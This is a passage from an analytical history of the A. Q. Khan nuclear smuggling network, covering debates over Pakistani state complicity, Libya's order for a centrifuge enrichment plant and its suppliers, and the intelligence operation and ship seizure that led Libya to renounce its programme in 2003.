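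Even if Pakistan paid cash for the missiles, there could still have been a nuclear deal. KRL was competing with the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which was working on solid-fuel missiles, and the Ghauri flew a year before the commission had an alternative ready. Khan may have added centrifuges to get the North Koreans to deliver faster. In that case, the government bought the missiles with money, and Khan used the government's centrifuge technology to help his own laboratory beat the commission. The lack of payments to Khan fits this explanation as well as it fits an exchange between governments.

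Satellite images of Pakistani aircraft in Pyongyang are better evidence of the missile trade than of government approval for the nuclear trade, though people often cite them as proof of that approval. In the summer of 2001, American satellites detected missile components going into a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang. Intelligence services assumed that Pakistan was paying with nuclear technology but, as Laufer notes, had no hard evidence. A plane flying out to collect missiles had room for centrifuges, and Khan could have sent them on an authorised flight without the government's approval.

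In 2000, after a foreign tip about "irregular cargo", Pakistani intelligence officers raided a chartered C-130 bound for North Korea. They found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. The IISS researchers infer from the raid that nobody routinely checked such flights. If Khan was warned, somebody who knew of the raid was protecting him.

### Did Khan act alone?

The Pakistani government maintains that Khan acted on his own, and Khan said the same in his televised confession of February 2004, the day before Musharraf pardoned him. The most developed case for this view is Clary's (2005) thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, which calls Khan "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Clary found no proof that the state knew of the transfers. He argued that the dangers to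 Pakistan were "too great, the benefits too small", and that bank accounts in several countries showed who had profited.

Khan had the freedom to act alone. Under General Zia ul-Haq, who ruled from 1977 to 1988, only the president could question what he imported or exported. KRL's security officers reported to Khan himself, and their job was to keep foreign spies out rather than to watch him. In 2000, investigators found that he had $8 million in bank accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu.

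Clary's argument about costs and benefits is convincing for Libya. Libya paid the network at least $100 million, a small sum for a government to risk its alliance with Washington over. The argument is much weaker for North Korea, because in that case Pakistan gained a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead far into India.

Other writers think that the army or civilian leaders approved some of the deals. Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, judges in *Khan's Nuclear Exports* (2008) that Zia himself probably approved the first, limited phase of cooperation with Iran, between 1986 and 1988. Zia's aides deny that he allowed the transfer of anything sensitive. The next army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, openly favoured helping Iran, and two American officials recalled him threatening to give it nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies authorising any transfers.

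The argument about North Korea rests mainly on the army's close involvement with KRL. Military personnel from the laboratory travelled with Khan, and defence ministry programmes were exempt from normal export controls. Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005), said it "borders on the incredible that the military leadership did not know".

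Khan's testimony is weak evidence for either side, because he kept changing it. When intelligence officers confronted him in 2003, he reportedly said that every army chief since Zia had known. On 1 February 2004 he told Musharraf that two aides of the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, both dead by then, had persuaded him to help Iran. According to the dossier's fourth chapter, Musharraf then produced intercepted letters in which Khan had advised the Iranians to blame only dead people. Three days later Khan took sole responsibility on television.

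In 2008 Khan retracted the confession. He told journalists that he had not made it of his own free will, and that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Musharraf's spokesman called this a lie. Khan had earlier claimed that Jehangir Karamat, army chief from 1996 to 1998, knew of an exchange with North Korea, and Karamat had denied the claim. The retraction is somewhat more credible than the confession because Khan no longer needed a pardon by 2008, but he was still under house arrest and wanted his reputation back.

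The IISS researchers concluded that the state's role varied by customer. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited their dossier, told an IAEA forum that Khan was both an official and a businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances". *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick 2007) describes a spectrum from Khan's purchases for Pakistan, which the state authorised and paid for, to the sales to Libya, which were almost entirely private business. On Iran, the researchers found sympathetic leaders but no evidence of a clear order to Khan. On North Korea, they found good reason to suspect that the state at least knew about the deal and let it go ahead. Pakistan's Foreign Office told Dawn that the dossier contained "nothing new".

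This third view fits the evidence best, although the evidence that officials tolerated Khan is much stronger than the evidence that they gave him orders. In 1989 the head of the ISI, the military intelligence service, told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan that the scientist was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president warned Khan to stay clear of the ISI. In 1996 Karamat ordered an audit of KRL, but the political leadership soon dropped it. Musharraf's own memoir is perhaps the most damaging source. He wrote that in early 1999, as army chief, he learned that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers were receiving secret briefings at KRL. He summoned Khan, who denied it. Musharraf did nothing more, and Khan kept his post for another two years.

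Foreign investigators could not establish the state's role because Pakistan never let them question Khan. Citing national security, it instead passed written questions from the United States to Khan and returned his answers, and it put questions to him for the IAEA and several other governments. By 2006 it had stopped, saying his interrogation was complete. Pakistan was more helpful with hardware. It sent centrifuges to Vienna from the same set as those sold to Iran, and tests there indicated that Pakistani enrichment had caused most of the contamination in Iran. Mishra argues that closing the case concealed the complicity of state agencies. But Pakistan would have had reason to keep foreigners away from Khan even if he had acted alone, because he knew the secrets of its own weapons.

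### What each answer would require

How far the Pakistani state was involved affects what other governments should do, and the same is true of the Chinese state's part in chip smuggling. If Khan was a rogue official, Pakistan mainly needed better control of its own laboratories, with regular audits, cargo inspections and security officers who guarded Khan but did not report to him. It also needed better laws, because in 2004 it had no export control legislation under which to charge him. Two months after his confession, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to adopt export controls. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, his testimony to the US Congress, Fitzpatrick (2007) called the follow-through "feeble, to the point of negligence". According to Clary, Pakistan deliberately gave Khan his independence to get a bomb quickly. A government in a similar hurry may not want controls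 that would stop an official from doing what Khan did.

New laws do little when officials know enough to stop a smuggler and choose not to, as may have happened with Khan in Pakistan. Other governments then have to make inaction worse for those officials than action. The United States was reluctant to put that pressure on Pakistan while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Musharraf could not risk opposing Washington, and American evidence became much harder for him to ignore.

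If the state itself was the seller, export licences offered no protection, because the government that issued them wanted the sale to go ahead. Other countries could still intercept shipments, impose sanctions or try to reduce the seller's need for the deal, but these measures can conflict. The sanctions that kept F-16s from Pakistan were a response to its nuclear programme, but they also gave it a reason to buy missiles from North Korea.

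Governments may also have to respond before they know which explanation is right. In the spring of 2003, the US State Department imposed sanctions on KRL for illegal missile transactions but said it did not have enough evidence to do the same for nuclear ones.

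## Libya's order for a complete enrichment plant

Unlike Iran and North Korea, Libya had few engineers or workshops that could copy what Khan sold, so the network agreed to deliver a whole uranium enrichment plant and help the Libyans assemble it. KRL had no such plant to spare, so Khan's partners had most of it made in Asia, Africa and Europe, sometimes by companies that had never dealt with Khan before.

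### From a rejected offer to 10,000 machines

Most accounts of the order begin with a meeting in Istanbul in 1997. B.S.A. Tahir, who organised the sale, told Malaysian police that he and Khan met two Libyans there who asked for centrifuges. One was Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, the head of Libya's nuclear programme, and Tahir knew the other only as Karim. His statements make up much of the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004).

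According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official as early as January 1984, three years before his first sale to Iran. The official declined because he thought Libya had too few trained people and too little industry to use it. Further meetings between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement, and in January 1991 Libya received design documents and some P-1 components. Libyan officials felt they had overpaid. The following year the UN Security Council placed an embargo on Libya, and much of the equipment it had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. The network later seems to have used this stock to fill Iran's second order.

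Libya left these early contacts out of the timeline it gave inspectors in December 2003. It added them in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network had told the IAEA about them.

Libya tried again in 1995, this time hoping to buy the P-2 centrifuge. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1s and parts for another 200. Two sample P-2s followed in September 2000. (The IAEA calls Libya's machines L-1 and L-2.) Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the number to 10,000, with all the motors, vacuum equipment and piping needed to run them. Parts for the P-2s began arriving in large quantities in December 2002.

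One of the two sample machines could not have enriched uranium because it lacked the coating that protects the metal from uranium hexafluoride. Dawn reported this from a study by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington. Libya had therefore seen at most one usable machine when it placed the network's largest known order.

Libya paid about $100 million over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004). Tahir told German investigators that he had handled $85 million of Libyan money, according to *Der Spiegel*, as cited in the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006). The two figures are compatible because Tahir may not have handled every payment. Even $100 million comes to only $10,000 for each centrifuge ordered, including the piping, a workshop and the training.

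The network also supplied uranium hexafluoride, in two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) gives about 1,600 kg for the large cylinder and 25 kg for each of the small ones. Press reports put the February delivery at 1.87 tons. If those were American short tons, that is 1.7 tonnes, close to the IAEA's figure.

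The Malaysian police wrongly described this material as enriched, and newspapers repeated the mistake. An IAEA follow-up report of the same title (August 2004) records that one small cylinder held depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and the other two held natural uranium. Tahir said Khan had told him that the uranium went by air from Pakistan to Libya. By 2008 the IAEA had established the cylinders' route but still could not confirm where the uranium came from.

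In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), Albright and Hinderstein trace the documents to information that Pakistan received from China in the early 1980s. They included handwritten notes on lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The notes made fun of a rival Pakistani programme, which suggests that people who worked for Khan took them. The warhead in the documents was too large for Libya's Scud missiles.

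Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had never acted on the documents or even checked whether they were credible. In May 2004 the agency called this "surprising", given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. Its inspectors later visited military research institutes, universities and workshops. By 2008 they had found no sign of weapons work and had concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

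### A million parts and ten weapons a year

David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, who then ran ISIS, agree with Laufer that each P-2 had roughly 100 different components and that Libya's order therefore required about a million parts. Many of the parts had to fit together very precisely, because even a slightly unbalanced centrifuge can destroy itself.

They also estimate that the plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten nuclear weapons a year. This can be roughly checked against their estimate that the 500 P-1s sold to Iran could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth in a year. At that rate, 10,000 P-1s would have produced about five bombs' worth. To reach ten, each P-2 would have to produce about twice as much as a P-1, which is plausible given the P-2's higher speed.

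All these figures assume a finished plant with every machine running. The IAEA found that companies or other organisations in 13 countries, including Liechtenstein and South Korea, had some part in making or shipping the equipment. The network had to coordinate their work without letting too many of them learn what the equipment was for.

### Tahir and the Dubai companies

Tahir, a Sri Lankan, took over his family's Dubai business, the SMB Group, when his father died in 1985. The group dealt in computers through SMB Computers and other firms. Tahir met Khan after winning contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to KRL. By his own account, he began working for Khan with the shipment of centrifuge parts to Iran in 1994 or 1995.

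Tahir ran the finances for Libya's order, found manufacturers and arranged the shipping. He knew what the goods were for. His ordinary business was his cover, since people would expect a computer dealer in Dubai to move money and freight around the world. Most of the items that inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of them more than once.

Peter Griffin, a British businessman, set up another Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, which his son Paul later ran. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin had planned Machine Shop 1001, a workshop where the Libyans could make centrifuge parts themselves. Tahir also said that Griffin had supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace for it, and had twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use the lathe. The IAEA confirmed that Libya had acquired such a workshop through the network in late 2001.

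Both Griffins denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment. When the Los Angeles Times reported their denials in November 2004, neither had been charged. Some documents connect their company with the network's suppliers. Shipping records show that it sent a specialised lathe to South Africa in 2000, and a packing list from August 2002 lists it as the recipient of a consignment from SCOPE. However, those goods went to a different Dubai firm on the instructions of a consultant at SCOPE. Lathes and aluminium parts also have many innocent uses, so these documents cannot show what the Griffins knew.

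### SCOPE and the Tinner family

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, made some of the least recognisable parts of the centrifuge. Tahir had first planned to have components made in Turkey, but in 2001 he took the business to the Scomi Group, a Malaysian company that served the oil industry. SCOPE, its new subsidiary, had a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. The roughly 30 permanent staff there believed they were making oil and gas equipment for a customer in Dubai.

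SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar Metal, a German company. The police noted that these were not controlled goods. Factory records show that the staff machined the metal into 14 types of part, though another passage in the police report gives the number as 12. SCOPE sent the parts to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had shipped anything to Libya.

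ISIS estimated that SCOPE made up to 15 per cent of all the components for Libya, or about 150,000 pieces. This is consistent with SCOPE making 14 of the roughly 100 types of part in each centrifuge. Yet its order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time, less than 4 per cent of what Libya reportedly paid. Middlemen probably took some of the difference. SCOPE's parts were also relatively cheap to make, because they were aluminium and did not spin.

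In October 2003 the Italian authorities removed five containers from a ship bound for Libya, the BBC China. The Malaysian police list 25,442 SCOPE parts from these containers, about a fortieth of what the whole plant needed. There were 2,208 casings but only 608 top spacers. SCOPE seems to have shipped each type of part as it finished a batch, so the boxes would not have held sets that fitted together.

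Urs Tinner, a Swiss citizen, was the consultant who had redirected the August 2002 consignment. Tahir sent him to SCOPE, where he became a full-time consultant in April 2002. He set up the machines and was one of the people in charge of buying the aluminium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). His father Friedrich, an engineer, had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. The police report alleges that Friedrich Tinner prepared safety valves and other centrifuge components, had European companies make many of them, and arranged their delivery to Libya through Dubai. Some of SCOPE's machines came through a Swiss company owned by his other son, Marco.

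SCOPE's staff told the police that whenever they finished a part, Urs Tinner took back his drawings and deleted the copies on the factory's computers. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003, and the staff said he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file. His behaviour suggests that he knew much more about the order than they did, although a consultant guarding a commercial design might also have collected the drawings.

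The police accepted SCOPE's denial that it had known what the parts were for, but they were in an awkward position. Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi had ordered the investigation, and a February 2004 AFP report in Dawn named his son Kamaluddin as the company's owner. In much of their report, the police argue that neither SCOPE nor Malaysia had broken any rules.

The company's denial is still believable. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the seized parts could not tell they were for a centrifuge. The boxes on the BBC China also carried SCOPE's logo, which a knowing smuggler would probably have left off. Albright and Hinderstein, who criticized Malaysia's export controls, agreed that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of what the network was doing. They added that many such suppliers had little reason, from either conscience or fear of punishment, to check the story they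 were given.

### Motors from Turkey

Workshops in Turkey made the centrifuge motors and the electrical equipment that controlled their speed. The workshops imported components from Europe and elsewhere, assembled them and sent the finished goods to Dubai with false end-user certificates. Tahir named two Turkish suppliers to the police. He said that Gunas Jireh, a former Siemens employee, had provided aluminium castings and a dynamo, and that Selim Alguadis, an engineer, had provided electrical cabinets and voltage regulators.

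The police published only Tahir's account of the two men. Motors and power supplies of this kind can also drive ordinary high-speed machinery, so the goods alone do not show whether the suppliers knew what they were for. The false certificates show that somebody wanted to hide where the goods were going, but not who it was.

Turkey's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group helped the network. Albright and Hinderstein explain that companies in member states could buy from other members with almost no checks on what they would do with the goods. South Africa was also a member.

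### The pipework from South Africa

The network needed a system of pipes, pumps and valves to feed uranium hexafluoride into the centrifuges and draw off the enriched and depleted streams. An engineer who built such a system would probably realise what it was. Tahir turned to a group of men who had worked on nuclear programmes before.

One of them was Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had worked for the vacuum equipment maker Leybold Heraeus and acknowledged supplying Pakistan in the 1980s. Tahir told the police that Lerch had tried and failed to get pipes in South Africa for Machine Shop 1001, although Libya had already paid. German authorities accused Lerch of receiving $4.25 million to help Libya develop nuclear weapons. His lawyers reportedly denied his guilt and called him a victim of intelligence agencies. In September 2007 South Africa told the IAEA's board that he had been a main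 actor in Libya's attempt to get the plant, according to a report by Mark Hibbs quoted in BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?*.

Lerch and Gerhard Wisser, a German who ran Krisch Engineering near Johannesburg, were at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Wisser told police that the South African order began there, when Tahir asked whether Krisch could make "certain pipe work systems", supposedly for an Emirati oil refinery. Wisser said he found this hard to believe but did not question it. He was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the commission of about a million dollars. Krisch no longer made piping, so he took the job to Johan Meyer, who owned Tradefin Engineering.

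Meyer had worked on uranium enrichment for South Africa's apartheid government. When Wisser brought him to Dubai, Tahir refused to meet him and told Wisser to pass on any messages by telephone. Meyer complained about the poor drawings from Pakistan and nicknamed an 18-inch stack of them "the beast". Wisser lent him Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer at Krisch, to improve the drawings.

By May 2003 the finished system stood two storeys high in Tradefin's factory. Workers tested it, took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers in the order needed to reassemble it. It weighed 200 tons, and a South African official valued it at $33 million.

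Sources disagree about how many centrifuges the system could serve. The Los Angeles Times reported 1,000, but South African prosecutors later put the number at 5,832 in their charge sheet. Libyan engineers told the IAEA that on a visit to another African country, almost certainly South Africa, they had studied a full set of equipment for 10,000 machines. The prosecutors' number is the most precise and is fairly close to Libya's first order of 5,000, so Tradefin may have been working from plans made before Libya increased its order.

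Someone drew up a fake contract for water treatment plants in Jordan as cover, naming "Professor Tahir" as the signatory. The containers were to leave through Mozambique.

Meyer admitted knowing that he was building equipment for uranium enrichment, but his lawyer said Meyer had not known which country it was for. Two Arab visitors who came to inspect the system said they were Egyptians and did not answer Meyer's question about the customer. Wisser said that shortly afterwards an alarmed Meyer told him a payment had arrived from Libya.

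Wisser and Geiges at first said they had thought the system was for water purification. A South African magistrate found that their explanations lacked "the ring of truth". The South African government (2007) announced that Wisser pleaded guilty in September 2007 to charges connected with supplying both Libya and Pakistan. DW reported his claim that he had believed the customer was Pakistan and had not suspected Libya until mid-2003. This may be true, since according to the charge sheet Geiges had already ordered part of an enrichment plant from Meyer in the late 1980s, and Meyer later found out that it had gone to Pakistan. But the claim also suited Wisser, because selling to a country that already had the bomb sounds less serious than helping Libya build one.

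The network seems to have chosen suppliers according to how much they had to know about the parts they made. SCOPE could make aluminium casings for a fictitious oil company because nobody there had to understand what they were for. Tradefin's engineers had to know what would flow through the pipes, so the network used old acquaintances and hid only the destination from them. The Malaysian police similarly thought that the suppliers who probably knew the purpose were mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, and that others had accepted an innocent explanation.

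### Why Libya never had a working plant

The most serious gap was the rotors, the spinning cylinders. The P-2's rotor is made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that is difficult to shape. Tradefin was supposed to make the rotors, and in late 2000 Gulf Technical Industries sent it the specialised lathe for the job. The right steel was not available in South Africa, according to Meyer's lawyer, and the lathe sat in the factory for months. At the end of 2001 Meyer sent it back to Dubai. American investigators later found it in Libya.

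SCOPE did not have the skill to make rotors either. ISIS could not establish whether the network had found anyone else to make them, though the Libyans might have tried to make their own in Machine Shop 1001. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had thousands of P-2 parts, but they were useless for enriching uranium without rotors, and the only rotating parts it had were those in the two samples.

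Much of the rest had not arrived or was still packed. Tradefin's 11 containers never left South Africa. In January 2004, IAEA inspectors found the P-2 parts in Libya still in unopened boxes. Deliveries continued after the Italian seizure. Tahir said he had forwarded electrical equipment from Turkey two weeks later, and a container that the authorities had missed on the BBC China reached Libya in March 2004.

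The plant would also have run short of uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight. The three cylinders from the network contained about 1.1 tonnes of uranium, including less than 8 kg of uranium-235. Grossi estimated that Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent could be enough for ten bombs, which implies about 26 kg of uranium-235 for each. By that measure, Libya had less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb, even if the plant had recovered all of it.

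To make ten bombs a year, Libya would have needed at least 55 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride annually. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes from the network, enough for less than five months.

Libya had enough uranium for decades but could not convert it into uranium hexafluoride. Between 1978 and 1981 it had imported more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. In the 1980s it bought a conversion plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary, but the plant came without assembly instructions or the equipment for making uranium hexafluoride. Libya stored most of the plant until 1998, then assembled part of it and later moved it for secrecy, but never processed any uranium with it.

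Even if the network had delivered everything, Libya would have been short of people who could run the plant. Foreign experts had trained its technicians in subjects including welding, computerised machining and gas handling, but the Libyans told the IAEA that none of this included practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges. They may have hoped to rely on the network, which had promised continuing technical help.

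Libya's experience with the simpler P-1 suggests how difficult this would have been. It received 20 assembled machines in 1997 but, by its own account, did not test one successfully until October 2000. It then began to install small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete by April 2002, when officials moved the equipment to another site because they feared discovery. Libya had supply problems here too, since the IAEA initially found that the parts for the other 200 machines had come without rotors or magnets. But Libya had not finished even the nine-machine cascade, although it had more than enough assembled machines for it.

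Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the P-2 plant in about four or five years if it had kept trying and nobody had exposed the network. Their estimate shows the project was a real danger, but it assumes that the network would have found a way to make 10,000 steel rotors and kept its engineers available to help. Libya would also have needed much more uranium hexafluoride to keep the plant running.

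## How the network was exposed in 2003–2004 and how its members were punished

British and American intelligence officers knew of Libya's order almost from the month Libya placed it, and for three years they watched the network and let its deliveries continue.

### What the agencies knew

In the 1990s, intelligence agencies had only scattered hints that Khan was selling nuclear technology. James Lawler, who led the CIA's operation against the network, has said they were slow to see that Pakistan's buyer had become a seller. The Tribune reported that his team at headquarters never had more than ten people. In Spyscape's podcast *Special Relationships, Part 3*, he says the operation began in late 1997 or early 1998. His team set up companies abroad that appeared to deal in equipment for weapons programmes, and within a few months members of the network came to do business with them. Michael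 Smith, a writer on intelligence who also took part in the podcast, gives much of the credit to GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, whose intercepts showed who belonged to the network and who might be worth recruiting.

Lawler is describing his own success, and secrecy rules keep him from giving details that anyone could check, but British assessments from the time support the outline of his account. By April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, had linked Khan to a supply of enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By September, the month Libya received its two sample P-2s, the committee reported that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades. By March 2002 it knew that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia.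 SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, shipped its first parts nine months later.

American agencies knew about as much. In 2005 the Robb–Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed to review American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reported in its chapter *Case Study: Libya* that by 2000 the agencies had information that the network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. They later learned that Libya had also bought a weapon design.

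The commission concluded that analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya owned but had a poor idea of what it could do with it. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later they moved the date up to 2007, which was never realistic because Libya could not finish a cascade of even nine machines. The commission blamed a habit of treating the purchase of parts as proof that a country could make them work.

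The agencies were also unsure how much Khan had charged Libya. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, repeats a story from the memoir of George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time. The CIA believed the price was $100 million, but when its officers mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million.

### Urs Tinner and the CIA

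The best-known informant is Urs Tinner, the Swiss consultant who set up SCOPE's machines. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in AFP's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, the CIA recruited him in 2000, and he eventually persuaded his father Friedrich and brother Marco to join him. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, which introduces an interview with Douglas Frantz, a journalist who co-wrote a book about the operation, says an agent code-named Mad Dog used drinks, dinners and blackmail to recruit a Swiss machinist, evidently Tinner.

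Friedrich Tinner gave a different account when the family stood trial in Switzerland in 2012. He said he had made the first contact himself, and that the family formalized its cooperation on 18 June 2003 in a $1 million contract with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, note in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that this made it sound as though the cooperation had started only in 2003. They report that Urs did not contradict his father.

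The date the CIA recruited Urs affects how much responsibility it bears for what SCOPE made. If the agency recruited him in 2000, one of its informants was helping to run the production of centrifuge parts in 2002 and 2003. An unnamed European intelligence official told the *New York Times* that Urs had persuaded his father and brother to keep supplying Khan while he was informing the CIA, according to Inside Story. If the family began working for the CIA only in June 2003, the agency hired people who had already done most of the damage. Friedrich's version is more convenient for Washington and matches the family's guilty plea, which covered their help to Libya up to June 2003. But a formal contract could easily have followed years of informal contact.

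Tinner left SCOPE suddenly in October 2003, taking his hard disk and personnel file. According to Arms Control Wonk's (2006) summary of Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the CIA coordinated his exit with the seizure of SCOPE's parts on their way to Libya.

### Whether to watch or to stop

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) quotes the argument in Tenet's memoir that an agency that acts on its first scrap of evidence may "just pull off the top" of a network, which then grows back. If the agency waits, it can trace everyone involved, but the goods keep moving in the meantime. British officials held back for similar reasons and also hoped to learn what Khan was supplying to other countries. In January 2003 the Joint Intelligence Committee was especially worried about Libya's progress, and the officials concluded that it had become too dangerous to let Khan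 continue. The seizure came nine months later.

Khan's removal from KRL in March 2001 is good evidence in favor of waiting. Musharraf later admitted that he had forced Khan out largely because of suspicions about proliferation, and *Dawn* reported that the *Washington Post* attributed the decision to quiet American and British pressure. The network kept operating after Khan lost his post, and Tahir signed the contract with SCOPE in December 2001. If the agencies had exposed Khan alone in 2000, Tahir and the European engineers might have carried on without him.

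Informants inside the network could also help sabotage its goods. The *New York Times* reported that the Tinners had helped the CIA send sabotaged equipment to Libya and Iran, and Urs Tinner made a similar claim on Swiss television, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009). The number of sabotaged parts is not publicly known, so it is hard to say how much this reduced the danger.

But while the agencies watched, Libya received uranium hexafluoride, the machine shop, the weapon documents and thousands of centrifuge parts. North Korea may have been receiving goods too. Inspectors could later collect the machinery from Libya, but they could not be sure they had every copy of the weapon documents.

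Libya ultimately did little with any of this, but the agencies could not be sure of that beforehand. American analysts were warning that Libya might have a bomb by 2007, so waiting looked riskier then than it does now.

Critics also fault the United States for how it handled Khan in the decades before 2000. Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* criticises Washington for making little attempt to break up his network, although American intelligence had tracked him for more than twenty years. Albright and Hinderstein write that Western agencies suspected Pakistani help for Iran's centrifuge programme by the early 1990s, and that the United States too often put other priorities first. Frantz argues that the CIA did brilliantly at getting sources inside the network but then failed to act on what they told it.

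Tenet's argument reasonably defends the agencies' waiting in the last three years, but not their inaction in the 1990s. For most of that decade, they had no comparable operation that early action could have spoiled. Iran received the P-2 drawings and parts for 500 centrifuges in the 1990s, and it had the engineers and workshops to use them. The earlier inaction therefore probably did more lasting harm than the later waiting.

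The waiting also did not lead to simultaneous arrests. Authorities arrested Wisser, Meyer, Urs Tinner and Lerch between August and November 2004, ten months or more after the seizure. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that premature publicity about the seizure warned members of the network, some of whom then destroyed evidence.

### The BBC China

In the autumn of 2003, British and American intelligence agencies learned that the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Tripoli. Smith attributes the tip to an MI6 agent inside the network, while Urs Tinner said on Swiss television that he had told the Americans. Both may be right, since the agencies were working together and had more than one source.

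The ship's manifest listed the cargo as "used machine parts". With German and Italian consent, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October (3 October according to Tobey). According to an account cited by RUSI, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. He had five 40-foot containers unloaded, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse nearby.

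The searchers missed at least one other container of centrifuge parts on the ship, made in Turkey. If they were working from a list of numbers, they would have found only what their informants knew about, and someone at the Malaysian factory would not necessarily have known what the Turkish workshops were sending. The container reached Libya in March 2004, after Gaddafi's government had given up the programme, and Laufer records that Gaddafi reported the delivery to American intelligence and the IAEA.

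The Bush administration presented the seizure as a success for its Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries agree to help one another stop such shipments. Tenet wrote that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with that program". Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who negotiated with Libya, thought the initiative was the reason the ship could be brought into harbour. Tobey, who served on Bush's National Security Council staff, thinks the seizure would almost certainly have happened anyway but was easier because Germany and Italy had already joined the initiative. That seems right, although cooperation would not have helped if nobody had known which containers to remove.

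### Why Libya gave up its programme

By the time the ship reached Taranto, Libya had been discussing its weapons with Britain and the United States for more than six months. It had sought reconciliation with the Clinton administration in the late 1990s, but the administration insisted that it first cooperate over the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Miller writes in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove* that British emissaries raised unconventional weapons with Gaddafi in 2002.

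In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air". At a meeting in April, Kusa admitted that Libya had violated nearly every arms control treaty it had signed. But he wanted a gesture from the other side first and said nothing about verification. Little changed over the summer. In September, Gaddafi told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file" and might accept "visits" by experts, though not inspections. They did not set a date.

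On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing about the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. This is possible, because Libya had placed the order in 2000, but it does not explain why the negotiators had kept quiet about the programme. The Libyans now agreed to a visit by British and American experts, who arrived on 19 October.

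The team left ten days later knowing that the Libyans were still hiding much of the nuclear programme. In late November, Kappes and his British colleague confronted them with more evidence. Smith says this included a recording secretly made in Casablanca of Khan talking to the head of Libya's nuclear programme. During a second visit in December, the Libyans acknowledged the weapons programme and the design documents from Khan. Libya publicly renounced its weapons on 19 December, but only after six hours of argument in London, a telephone call from Tony Blair to Gaddafi and several drafts.

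Americans disagreed about the reason for Gaddafi's decision. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, credited Bush's threats. He told The Washington Times (2004) that Gaddafi decided to "come clean" once Bush had made it clear that Gaddafi's position was dangerous. Takeyh, a specialist on the region, saw Libya as evidence for containment, sanctions and diplomacy rather than the use of force.

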